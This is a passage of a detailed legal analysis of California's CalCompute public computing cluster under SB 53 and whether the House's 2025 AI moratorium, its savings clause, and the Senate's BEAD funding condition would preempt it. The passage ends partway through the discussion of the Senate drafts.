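# CalCompute and the exceptions for computing infrastructure and AI adoption in federal preemption of state AI laws

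## What CalCompute is and what federal preemption would do to it

CalCompute is a public cloud computing cluster that California lawmakers first proposed in 2024 and that nobody has yet built. It is authorized by Section 3 of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. Most of SB 53 places safety and transparency duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Federal policymakers have repeatedly tried to override state rules of that kind. Ropes & Gray's *Trump attempts to preempt state AI regulation through executive order* (2025), a law firm's client alert, describes two failed attempts in Congress, through a budget bill and then a defense bill, before President Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. In March 2026 the White House called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, as Stateside's *Federal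 AI Preemption vs. State Reality* (2026) reports.

Some of these federal texts exempt state laws that help AI spread or that concern computing infrastructure. CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, at first appears to be such a law. Published commentary on preemption seldom mentions it, so whether preemption would reach CalCompute or the exceptions would spare it has to be judged mostly from the wording of the state and federal texts, and much of the answer is inference.

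### Why researchers want a public cluster

A computing cluster is a large number of computers connected closely enough to work on one problem as a single machine would. Training a modern AI model takes a cluster because the arithmetic would take far too long on one computer. A cloud cluster is one that people use over a network without owning it.

SB 53 does not define the term. Its predecessor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined it in order to regulate private operators. The definition covered machines that share data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and can train AI. A cluster that just met this definition would need about eleven and a half days at its full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training above which SB 53 applies its safety rules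 to a model. Real training runs are slower. SB 53 does not require CalCompute to be any particular size.

The argument for a public cluster is that companies have far more computing power than universities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April 2025 hearing, drew on a Washington Post article from March 2024. Meta was then aiming to acquire 350,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI calculations, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022 the technology industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics produced three. Scholars who need computing power often have to find a corporate partner, and some researchers told the newspaper that this pushes their work toward commercial uses.

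The GPU comparison is a little unfair because it sets one company's purchasing target against a single research group's equipment, and the figures are now old. But the count of models supports the same conclusion. A public cluster would let researchers and small companies run large experiments without first making a deal with a technology company.

### Three parts in three codes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has three operative parts, each in a different state code. Section 2 adds a chapter to the Business and Professions Code that governs AI developers. Section 3 adds the CalCompute plan to the Government Code as section 11546.8. Section 4 adds a chapter to the Labor Code that protects employees who report dangers.

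The obligations on developers depend on size. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the Labor Code chapter, frontier developers may not stop safety staff from reporting dangers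 or punish them for doing so. A large developer that breaks the publication or reporting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The publication, reporting and whistleblower rules make up the law's *safety duties*, and all of them bind private companies.

Section 5(a) makes the act severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, those that can work without it remain in force. Under Section 5(e), the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The CalCompute section can work without the safety duties, so on this wording it should remain in force even if federal law preempts them.

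### The CalCompute section, clause by clause

Section 11546.8 places a consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which also houses California's Department of Technology, to develop a framework for creating CalCompute. Under subdivision (b), the framework is to promote both the "development and deployment" of AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". At a minimum, it must do so by encouraging research and innovation that benefit the public and by widening access to computing resources.

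The word "deployment" matters here because the House's 2025 bill exempted state laws that help AI to be deployed from preemption. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, but only for its chapter in the Business and Professions Code. In the CalCompute section, the word presumably has its ordinary, looser meaning.

Subdivision (c) requires the consortium to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible". If it is placed there, subdivision (j) lets the university accept private donations for it. Under subdivision (d), CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", people to operate and maintain it, and people to train and support its users. The section does not name the owner, but it most likely means that the state or the university would own the machines and that vouchers for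 commercial cloud services alone would not be enough. Subdivision (e) requires the consortium to comply with labor and workforce law.

Subdivision (f) requires GovOps to send the consortium's report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027. The report must contain seven elements:

- a survey of the cloud computing platforms that public, private and nonprofit bodies already have in California;
- the cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money;
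- recommendations on governance and day-to-day operation;
- recommended terms of use, including a way to choose users and projects;
- a study of the state's technology workforce and of fair routes into it;
- details of any proposed partnership, contract or license with a company or other nongovernmental body, showing that it respects subdivisions (c) and (d);
- ways to give priority to the existing public sector workforce.

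The consortium has 14 members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight: four from the University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Members receive expenses but no pay. The consortium dissolves once its report reaches the Legislature, so it cannot run a cluster, and SB 53 creates no other body to do so. Building CalCompute would require a further decision and a lot of money.

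Even the report depends on funding, because subdivision (k) keeps the whole section inoperative until the state appropriates money for it in a budget act or another measure. SB 53 itself appropriated nothing. Until lawmakers provide funds, the statutory consortium cannot exist and, on a plain reading, the deadline binds no one. By late 2026 they had provided none, and an independent group of volunteers had organized to write a report instead. In the state's register of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists the framework as due from GovOps on January 1, 2027, without mentioning the funding condition, and in August 2026 it showed no filing. The section does not extend the deadline if the money comes late.

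California has so far enacted an order to design CalCompute and report on it, and that order is dormant. The section puts no duty on private companies, sets no standard for AI models, and contains no license, fee or penalty. The terms of use come closest to governing private conduct, since a startup would have to accept them to use the machines. But the consortium could only recommend such terms, and a startup that disliked them could buy its computing elsewhere. The report might also recommend a charge on AI companies as a source of money, but that would be a different kind of measure and would need its own legal basis.

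Official descriptions tend to make the provision sound bigger than it is. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, credits the bill with "creating" the cluster and calls this an industrial policy for AI. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) announced "a public option for cloud computing". The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the consortium's work more carefully, but it applies the name CalCompute to the consortium instead of the cluster. It also lists the provision under "Innovation", separately from transparency, safety and accountability. All three descriptions would help a lawyer argue that the CalCompute section promotes AI.

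An opponent would also have passages to quote. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener described a cluster that would give startups and researchers the resources to develop large-scale AI systems. In the committee's analysis for the September hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener described one that would "conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of such systems. The committee wrote in both analyses that the cluster would support "AI research and safety testing", but the CalCompute section does not mention safety testing. If a federal exception depends on a state law's purpose, each side will have quotations, but the enacted text leans toward research and access.

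### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The CalCompute section of SB 53 is nearly identical to one in SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which passed both houses in August 2024. In SB 1047, the report was due a year sooner, on January 1, 2026, the money had to come through a budget act, and the consortium had no end date. SB 1047 also included a finding that the state has an essential role in making computing power accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as to large companies. SB 53's sixteen findings deal with AI's benefits, its risks and the value of transparency, and none mentions access to computing, so subdivision (b) is the only part of the enacted law that indicates CalCompute's purpose.

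SB 1047's other provisions were much more demanding than SB 53's. The bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors and build in the ability to shut a model down. It would also have required private operators of computing clusters to keep records on certain customers, while planning a public cluster. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In the passage of the veto message that the Assembly committee quotes, he accepted the need for safety rules but wanted them to be based on an empirical analysis of AI systems. That objection did not concern the public cluster. Newsom then convened a working group of experts to supply the analysis.

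SB 53 began without any of the safety rules that now make up most of it, apart from whistleblower protection. Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025 as only a statement of intent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as first amended on February 27, replaced that statement with whistleblower protections and the CalCompute section, which kept its section number from SB 1047. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as amended a second time on March 27, made members' service unpaid and required the consortium to dissolve after reporting. These additions moved the appropriation clause to its present letter, (k).

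The July 8 amendments added the publication and incident-reporting rules, three weeks after the working group released its final report. The Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative tracking page. The page also lists further amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5, and final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. In July the bill's subject line still began with "CalCompute", but by September it read "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

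The bill drew opposition after lawmakers added safety rules. In April, when it contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition. By July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the concessions lawmakers made in response, which included dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of the listed concessions concerns CalCompute. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the official digests of successive versions, shows that the wording of the CalCompute paragraph did not change while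 lawmakers rewrote the paragraphs around it.

This history suggests that the industry objected to the duties on developers, not to CalCompute. Companies did not necessarily welcome a public cluster, though, and may have thought an unfunded study was not worth fighting. The CalCompute section existed before the safety duties were added, which supports the argument for judging it separately.

### Preemption, and two questions for each federal text

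Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. At the state level, SB 53 similarly overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into two kinds. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. Implied preemption occurs when a court infers the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. Courts have inferred it where federal rules occupy a whole field, such as nuclear safety, and where state and federal law conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals.

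When a court decides how a federal law affects state law, Congress's purpose is the "ultimate touchstone", and the court looks for it first in the law's text. Judges have sometimes also presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers unless it makes that clear. California could not count on this presumption to resolve an ambiguous phrase in CalCompute's favor. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has invoked it inconsistently and in 2016 appeared to rule it out for express preemption clauses, and that lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly that ruling applies.

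A moratorium is a temporary ban. Under a moratorium on enforcement, a state law remains law, but the state may not enforce it until the moratorium ends. An exception, usually called a savings clause, exempts some state laws from preemption.

A funding condition leaves state law valid, so it is not preemption. Congress offers money on terms, and a state that dislikes the terms can turn down the money and keep its law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) describes such conditions as a way to encourage recipients to change their policies or conduct. A condition can therefore still put pressure on a state, and how much depends on the amount of money at stake.

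For each federal text, the first question is whether it overrides the CalCompute section, and the second is whether an exception spares the section. A provision outside the override needs no exception and doesn't have to meet an exception's conditions, so the first question matters even though CalCompute seems to fit the exceptions for infrastructure and adoption. If the federal text sets a funding condition, the first question becomes whether keeping the section, or acting on it, would violate the terms of the funding.

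If Congress barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, the ban would cover the safety duties, since they govern what developers publish and report, and the Attorney General enforces those rules with penalties. The ban probably wouldn't cover the CalCompute section, which directs a state agency to convene 14 people and submit a report. That section regulates no model and contains hardly anything to enforce, especially while subdivision (k) keeps it inoperative. If the ban instead covered any state law *relating to* AI, it would very likely include the CalCompute section, because CalCompute exists to support AI. Whether the section survived would then depend on the exception.

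Whether an exception for laws that promote AI would cover section 11546.8 also depends on whether the section is considered separately from the rest of SB 53. The exception would probably not cover the act as a whole, which mainly imposes duties on developers, but the section alone fits it far better. The act's structure supports considering the section separately, because it is in its own code, has its own condition for taking effect, and can remain in force even if the rest of the act does not. But a federal text may define its terms differently, and California's arrangement of its codes would not bind a federal court.

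A state law covered by an exception may still be preempted. The Congressional Research Service notes that a law outside the terms of an express preemption clause can still be open to implied preemption. To use that argument against CalCompute, a challenger would have to identify a federal purpose that a state plan for computing power obstructs.

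## The House moratorium of May 2025 and its exception for laws that facilitate AI

The first attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI was a clause in H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that President Trump called the "big, beautiful bill". The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), a May 11 draft of the bill's communications provisions, would have barred states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. In a session that began on May 13, the committee voted 29 to 24 against a Democratic motion to strike the ban, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*, an advocacy report from 2026. Axios (2025) reported the same margin for the committee's approval of the communications provisions. House Republicans then reworded the ban and exempted criminal penalties, and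 the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a news report from an association of privacy professionals. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), so it never took effect.

SB 53 was still pending when the House voted, four months before Governor Newsom signed it. Nobody has ever applied the House moratorium to CalCompute, so most of the conclusions below are inferences from the moratorium's wording. The wording is still worth examining because the Senate's June draft was "largely similar", according to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

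The ban covered any enforcement during the ten years after H.R. 1 became law, even of laws that states passed during those years. SB 53's timing alone would therefore not have protected it.

### What there is to enforce

Section 43201(c) of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, in the version that the U.S. House passed, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". An automated decision system is a computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, pointed out that the ban would have worked much like a broad preemption law, though it was not preemption in the traditional sense.

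For CalCompute, the most important word in the moratorium is "enforce", which usually means making somebody obey a law. SB 53's safety duties can be enforced in this sense, since the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish its safety framework. The CalCompute section requires the Government Operations Agency to send a consortium's report to the Legislature. In sending it, the agency would be carrying out the law, and it's hard to see whom it would be enforcing the law against. The closest thing to enforcement would be a lawsuit asking a court to order the agency to file a late report, but the agency has no duty to file one while the section remains unfunded.

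Another part of H.R. 1 supports this reading. Section 44101, which immediately follows the AI provisions in the Energy and Commerce Committee's title of the bill, postpones a Medicare rule by forbidding the Secretary of Health and Human Services to "implement, administer, or enforce" it. The drafters used this broader wording to stop officials from doing anything under the rule, but for state AI laws they used only "enforce". If the difference was deliberate, California could have spent the ten years planning, funding and probably even running a public cluster.

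The exception has a use even if "enforce" has its usual, narrow meaning. A state might forbid its cities to ban driverless taxis, for example, and sue a city that banned them anyway. The exception would protect that lawsuit. A challenger would answer that states seldom punish anyone under laws that simplify permits or help AI to be deployed, so the exception makes little sense if the ban covers only enforcement in the narrow sense. Courts do prefer readings that give every clause an effect. But the exception's heading is "rule of construction", and legislators often write such clauses to remove doubt.

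The rest of the ban's wording also favors CalCompute. The committee's draft covered any law "regulating" AI, while the version the House passed covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" it. These words describe constraints on AI, and a plan to supply more computing power does not constrain it. A challenger could argue that a state regulates AI whenever it sets terms for the kind of AI it will support, but that reading would make a great deal of ordinary public spending count as regulation.

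Haykel's white paper is the closest thing to an outside opinion. It rates how likely the proposals were to void various state laws. Those it considers likely to be voided include an Illinois rule on employers' use of AI and a Utah law that requires companies to disclose AI to consumers, both of which bind private parties. Haykel rated two laws about state agencies' own use of AI unlikely to be voided. One was California's SB 896 of 2024, which among other things requires annual analyses of the risks that generative AI poses to the state's critical infrastructure. SB 896 resembles the CalCompute section because both assign state officials to conduct a study.

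Haykel reasoned that SB 896 does not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. The rating seems right, but this reasoning is weak because California agencies buy AI from companies that sell it nationwide. A better reason is that SB 896 governs how the state conducts its own business, and the same is true of CalCompute.

Haykel found Maine's facial recognition law a harder case. He thought the moratorium might void the law because the law stops public bodies from making certain agreements with outside companies. The CalCompute section is slightly similar, because the report it requires must show that any proposed contract with a company is compatible with a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform". But the section prohibits no contracts, and no company loses business because of it.

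The House text does not specify who could challenge a state law in court. The Center for American Progress warned that private companies, as well as the federal government, could have sued under the moratorium and tied states up in court for years. A company would struggle to show that an unfunded report had harmed it, but a cloud provider that lost customers to a working CalCompute would have a stronger claim of harm.

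The CalCompute section, taken by itself, was therefore probably outside the ban and did not need the exception.

### Three conditions joined by "and"

The exception becomes important if a court takes a broader view of the ban. It protects a law that meets all of these conditions:

- **Purpose and effect.** The law's "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal impediments to AI or facilitate its "deployment or operation". Alternatively, it may be to streamline certain official procedures in a way that helps people adopt AI.
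- **Requirements.** The law puts no substantive requirement on AI. The text's examples are requirements about design, performance, the handling of data, documentation, civil liability, taxes and fees. A requirement is acceptable if it comes from federal law, or if a general law applies it in the same manner to other systems that do comparable things.
- **Fees.** The law charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

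A law must meet all three conditions to qualify for the exception, because the word "and" precedes the condition on fees. A law that burdens nobody does not qualify if its main purpose is something other than helping AI. Requiring developers to file paperwork also disqualifies a law, even if it promotes AI. Read literally, the committee's draft was stricter. It joined helping deployment and streamlining procedures with "and", so a law would have needed both as its primary purpose. The version that passed required only one.

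Published descriptions of the exception are often looser than its wording. Haykel and Center for American Progress Action both say the House exempted, or tried to exempt, laws of general application. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued at a hearing that states could still use consumer protection laws that do not target AI, according to IAPP. Under the text, however, general application only excuses a requirement or fee that would otherwise disqualify a law from the exception. A general fraud statute can't meet the first condition because its primary purpose is not the deployment of AI. The best argument that the moratorium would not block such a statute is that it doesn't regulate AI.

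Under the actual wording, CalCompute's purpose and effect must qualify, even if it puts no requirements on AI. The looser reading might save any law that puts no requirements on AI.

The streamlining alternative does little to bring CalCompute within the exception. It covers "licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement, or reporting procedures". Procurement and reporting seem relevant, since California would have to procure a cluster and the CalCompute section calls for a report. But streamlining a procedure means making it faster or simpler, and the section does this to no procedure. It adds a consortium and a report, and calls for recommendations on a new process for choosing users.

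The list of procedures includes procurement, so a law that let agencies buy chatbots more quickly would fit the wording well. Center for American Progress Action overlooks this when it argues that the list only makes sense as a reference to data centers, because states use these procedures mainly for physical construction. A future California law that sped up permits for CalCompute's building would also fit, but the existing CalCompute section must rely on the words about deployment and operation.

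### Deployment, development and a cluster that does not exist

California would have a good argument that CalCompute's purpose fits the exception. Under subdivision (b), the framework is for a cluster that "advances the development and deployment" of AI, partly by giving more people access to computing power. Subdivision (d) requires staff to "facilitate the use of CalCompute", which is close to the wording of the federal exception.

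Section 43201 of H.R. 1 also gives the Commerce Department $500 million, partly to "facilitate" the adoption of AI models within the department. If federal spending can facilitate AI, state spending on computers presumably can too.

A challenger would start by pointing out that the exception refers to "deployment or operation" but not to development. Developing a model means designing and training it, while deploying it means putting it to use. The main argument for a public cluster is that academics and small companies can't train large models without one. The federal spending provisions strengthen this objection because they refer to the "deployment of commercial artificial intelligence", which plainly means putting finished products to use.

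California could reply that clusters also run finished models. A university group might use CalCompute to study how a trained model behaves, and a startup might use it to serve customers. Both would be operating AI, though how much of the cluster's time would go to such work depends on terms of use that nobody has written. This reply is stronger than arguing that nobody can deploy a model before somebody has developed it, which would make "deployment" cover nearly everything in AI.

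A challenger could next point to the kind of AI that CalCompute is meant to promote, which the section describes as "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". A court could conclude from this that California's real purpose is to steer AI, using computing power as the inducement. But only the *primary* purpose matters under the exception. A program can favor certain uses and still exist mainly to help people use the technology, much as a public library can choose its books and still exist to promote reading. The challenger's argument would be stronger if the eventual terms of use were mostly safety conditions and had little to do with access.

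The most serious difficulty is that CalCompute has had no effect. The exception requires a primary purpose *and effect*, and a cluster that hasn't been built doesn't help anyone deploy or operate AI. Even if the CalCompute section were funded, it would produce only a report. A court might consider the effect the law would have if the plan succeeded. The text doesn't call for this or rule it out, and legislators who wanted to encourage AI would hardly have wanted to protect a finished cluster but not the plan for it.

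The same fact helps California argue that the ban does not apply, because a law with no effect on AI yet does not limit, restrict or regulate it. A challenger would have to argue that the section does enough to count as regulation but too little to count as facilitation. That is possible in principle but awkward to argue about an unfunded study.

### Is the cluster itself an AI system?

The CalCompute section seems at first to meet the condition on requirements easily, because its duties fall on the agency and the consortium. Their report is a kind of documentation, but it documents a state project, while the condition concerns requirements on AI.

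However, H.R. 1 defines an AI system as a "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that uses AI to operate, even if only "in part". Center for American Progress Action argues that this includes data centers, because they contain equipment that runs AI and are also managed using AI. In a May 2025 letter about the committee's draft, the National Conference of State Legislatures similarly warned that the ban would get around states' authority to regulate the "permitting, construction and operation of data centers".

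If a data center can be an AI system, CalCompute can be one too. Subdivision (d)'s rule that CalCompute must include a fully owned platform would then look like a design requirement on an AI system.

Whether a computing cluster meets the definition depends on what it means to operate "using" AI. A cluster runs whatever programs its users submit, and it works equally well for AI programs and conventional weather models. On this reading, the hardware runs AI but does not use AI to operate. The words "in part" leave some room for the opposite conclusion, because the software that schedules the cluster's jobs or controls its cooling may well use AI.

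Center for American Progress Action also takes "utility" to refer to services such as electrical power. The committee's draft suggests a narrower meaning, because it also listed "software" and "application", and alongside those words a utility is most naturally a small program that helps maintain a computer. The House dropped those two words and kept "hardware", so the argument about data centers has some basis. But Center for American Progress Action was criticizing House members who had voted for the bill and were campaigning on local control of data centers, and a broad reading of the ban suited that criticism.

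If a court did decide that CalCompute was an AI system, the condition on purpose would be easier to meet, because a law that plans and staffs an AI system helps it to operate. The condition on requirements would be harder to meet, because California would have to argue that an owner who decides what to buy is not imposing a requirement on anything. This is a natural reading of "impose", and it resembles the distinction that some Supreme Court cases draw between a state that buys and a state that regulates. However, the House text does not expressly exempt systems that a state owns.

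The argument about hardware is probably the best way to bring the CalCompute section within the ban, since it treats a specification for a public computer as regulation of an AI system. But a specification that regulates an AI system is very likely also a design requirement, which would make the exception unavailable. If the specification does not regulate an AI system, the section probably never needed an exception. The exception would therefore decide the matter only if a court read "regulating" broadly enough to include public investment and "requirement" narrowly enough to leave out the terms of that investment. As a result, CalCompute's apparent resemblance to the laws the House wanted to protect helps California less than it seems to.

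The section as enacted raises no problem over fees because it imposes none, and a recommendation about funding sources would not count as a fee. If CalCompute later billed its users, the state would need to keep its rates close to cost and charge the same hourly rate for AI training as for other computing, such as climate simulation.

A fee aimed specifically at AI would be barred even if it were reasonable, because the list of forbidden requirements also includes fees. The only exceptions to that list are for requirements under federal law and those under general laws that treat AI the same as other systems. A separate measure, the surcharge that the agency proposed in November 2026 on fees that AI developers pay to outside verifiers, would face the same obstacle.

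### One law or one section

The analysis so far has treated the CalCompute section as a separate law. But the exception protects "any law or regulation" that meets the conditions, and H.R. 1 does not define "law". If the word means a whole act, the conditions apply to all of SB 53, which mainly puts duties on developers. SB 53 would fail the conditions on purpose and requirements, so the exception would not protect any of it, including CalCompute.

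The best evidence for this reading is the exemption for criminal penalties a few lines later, which protects "any provision of a law or regulation", and only "to the extent that" a violation carries a criminal penalty. The exception for laws that facilitate AI does not single out provisions in this way, and courts often presume that legislators who use different words in neighboring clauses mean different things. The criminal exemption would not have protected SB 53, whose penalties are civil.

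But this contrast may be an accident of drafting. The committee's draft protected "any law or regulation" that helped AI but had no criminal exemption, which House Republicans added later. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups and would help preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. Because the two clauses were written at different times, their different wording is weaker evidence of a plan than it would be if they had been written together.

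A single provision can carry both a civil fine and a prison sentence. The phrase "to the extent that" in the criminal exemption would let a state keep prosecuting people under such a provision while the moratorium suspended the civil fine. The House needed the phrase to separate the two penalties, so its use there doesn't prove that the House wanted courts to judge every other law as a whole.

The ban also refers to "any law or regulation", which is another reason to doubt the whole-act reading. Legislatures often put unrelated subjects in one act, as the House did in H.R. 1, which covered food assistance, Medicaid and tax rates as well as AI. If "law" meant the whole act, a state whose budget act contained one paragraph restricting AI could not enforce any part of that act for ten years.

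Haykel's discussion of the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (HB 4) raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The act lets Texans see, correct and delete their personal data, and opt out of automated profiling. Haykel thought the opt-out might count as regulating AI, in which case "HB 4 would presumably be voided". "HB 4" may just be shorthand for the opt-out. Taken literally, though, the statement would mean that a clause on profiling could void the right to delete one's data, even though, as Haykel noted, the proposals were not intended to prohibit state privacy laws.

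A court is much more likely to apply the ban provision by provision. A word normally has the same meaning throughout a section, so if "law" can mean a single provision in the ban, it should also be able to mean a single provision in the exception.

The whole-act reading would also make CalCompute's exemption depend on the rest of the bill. It would be strange if the plan became less helpful to AI because lawmakers had added rules about something else to the same bill. A label for a whole bill can also misdescribe its parts. Even before lawmakers added the safety duties, AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, classified the bill as applying primarily to the private sector, although the bill's first section was the plan for a public cluster.

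The provision-by-provision reading is better overall, but not by enough that California could have relied on it. The House could have settled the question by writing "any provision" in both places.

Even the whole-act reading would not necessarily have stopped CalCompute. If a court had treated SB 53 as one law, found that it regulated AI and refused to apply the exception, California could not have *enforced* SB 53, but writing a report is probably not enforcement. To stop CalCompute, the court would also have had to decide that "enforce" includes every way of carrying out a law.

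### Empire AI, a public cluster with its own law

New York has a public computing project established under a law separate from the state's rules for AI developers. New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), section 361 of the state's Economic Development Law, provides for a state-owned research and computing facility at the University at Buffalo. A nonprofit corporation, the Empire AI consortium, builds and manages it. The state budget for 2024–25 provided $250 million, and the State University of New York (SUNY) committed another $25 million over ten years, according to New York State Senate's *State Legislators Announce Major Investment In Artificial Intelligence At University At Buffalo* (2024). SUNY announced a fall 2024 start for research, six months after the budget, which was possible because the Simons Foundation, a private charity,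 had donated the first computing power and expert staff.

Haykel named New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, and California's vetoed SB 1047 as legislation that both the House and Senate proposals would curb, because such bills impose design, documentation and performance requirements on advanced AI. SB 1047 was an obvious target of the moratorium, and it also contained a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The RAISE Act began as a bill separate from Empire AI, New York's public cluster, so a court could suspend the act without considering Empire AI.

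Empire AI would also have had a stronger case for the exception than CalCompute. It had begun work before the House voted, so a court could have examined its effect. The legislators who announced it predicted that it would "expand the use of artificial intelligence across New York", which is closer to deployment and operation than CalCompute's emphasis on research and access.

The comparison also helps with two of the disputes about wording, the first of which is over the meaning of "law". Empire AI has its own section in New York's code, but it did not come from an act of its own. *N.Y. Urban Development Corporation Act § 16-II* (2024), a companion provision on reporting about the project, came from Part TT of chapter 58 of the state's 2024 laws, an act with many parts. The primary purpose of that entire act was clearly not to facilitate AI. A court would have to look at the part on Empire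 AI separately to find a law of the kind the House wanted to protect, and the same method would single out the CalCompute section within SB 53.

The other dispute is about hardware. *N.Y. Economic Development Law Section 361* (Public.Law, 2024) directs state bodies to work with the consortium to maximize the energy efficiency of the facility's equipment and minimize its emissions. This provision would disqualify Empire AI from the exception if a public cluster counted as an AI system and instructions about the state's own equipment counted as requirements on AI. A House majority that wanted to encourage AI probably did not want that result for a $250 million public investment. The same reasoning weakens the objection to CalCompute's "fully owned" platform.

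Passing CalCompute as a separate bill would have let California avoid the dispute over the whole act, but not the questions about development and effect, which come from the CalCompute section itself. The table shows how each test in the House text applies to that section and to SB 53 as a whole. No court has considered any of these questions.

| Test in section 43201(c) | CalCompute section alone | SB 53 as a whole |
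|---|---|---|
| Is it a law that limits, restricts or otherwise regulates AI? | Probably not; it directs a state agency to submit a report | Yes, because of the safety duties |
| Is there anything to enforce? | Hardly anything, and nothing while it is unfunded | Yes, through civil penalties |
| Is its primary purpose to facilitate the deployment or operation of AI? | Probably, though much of the purpose is development | No |
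| Is that also its primary effect? | Doubtful until a cluster exists | No |
| Does it streamline procedures to help people adopt AI? | No | No |
| Is it free of substantive requirements on AI? | Probably, unless the cluster counts as an AI system | No |
| Does it avoid prohibited fees and bonds? | Yes; it charges none | Yes; it charges none |
| Does it meet all three conditions of the exception? | Uncertain, mainly because of the effect test | No |
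| Likely result | California could proceed, most likely because the ban does not reach the section | California could not enforce the safety duties for ten years |

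## The Senate's June 2025 offer of AI infrastructure money to states that paused AI regulation

Republicans were passing H.R. 1 by budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions out of such bills if they have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, and the House's ban on enforcing state AI laws did not obviously affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, responded by attaching the ban to $500 million of new money that states could spend on AI infrastructure.

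CalCompute was a state plan that federal legislation might override, but it was also the kind of project that the Senate's proposed infrastructure money might have paid for.

### Four drafts in one month

The money was to pass through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet service to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, runs the program and had divided $42.45 billion among the states and territories. *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner, 2025), by a former NTIA chief counsel, reported that as of June 2025 NTIA had *obligated*, or legally committed, all of that money, but the states could not draw on most of it without further approvals.

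Cruz's committee released its first draft on June 5. The Transparency Coalition's post *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints the text. Under subsection (p), "no amounts made available to carry out this section may be obligated" to a state that violates the moratorium in subsection (q). NTIA could also take back grants it had already awarded.

Subsection (q) did not mention funding, although the moratorium looked like a funding condition. The subsection provided that "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" AI regulation for ten years, and the BEAD statute, the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, defines an eligible entity as a state. The Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* argued that the draft therefore banned every state from enforcing its AI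 rules, whether or not it took the money. The wording supports that argument, so even a state that gave up its broadband grant would still have been under the moratorium.

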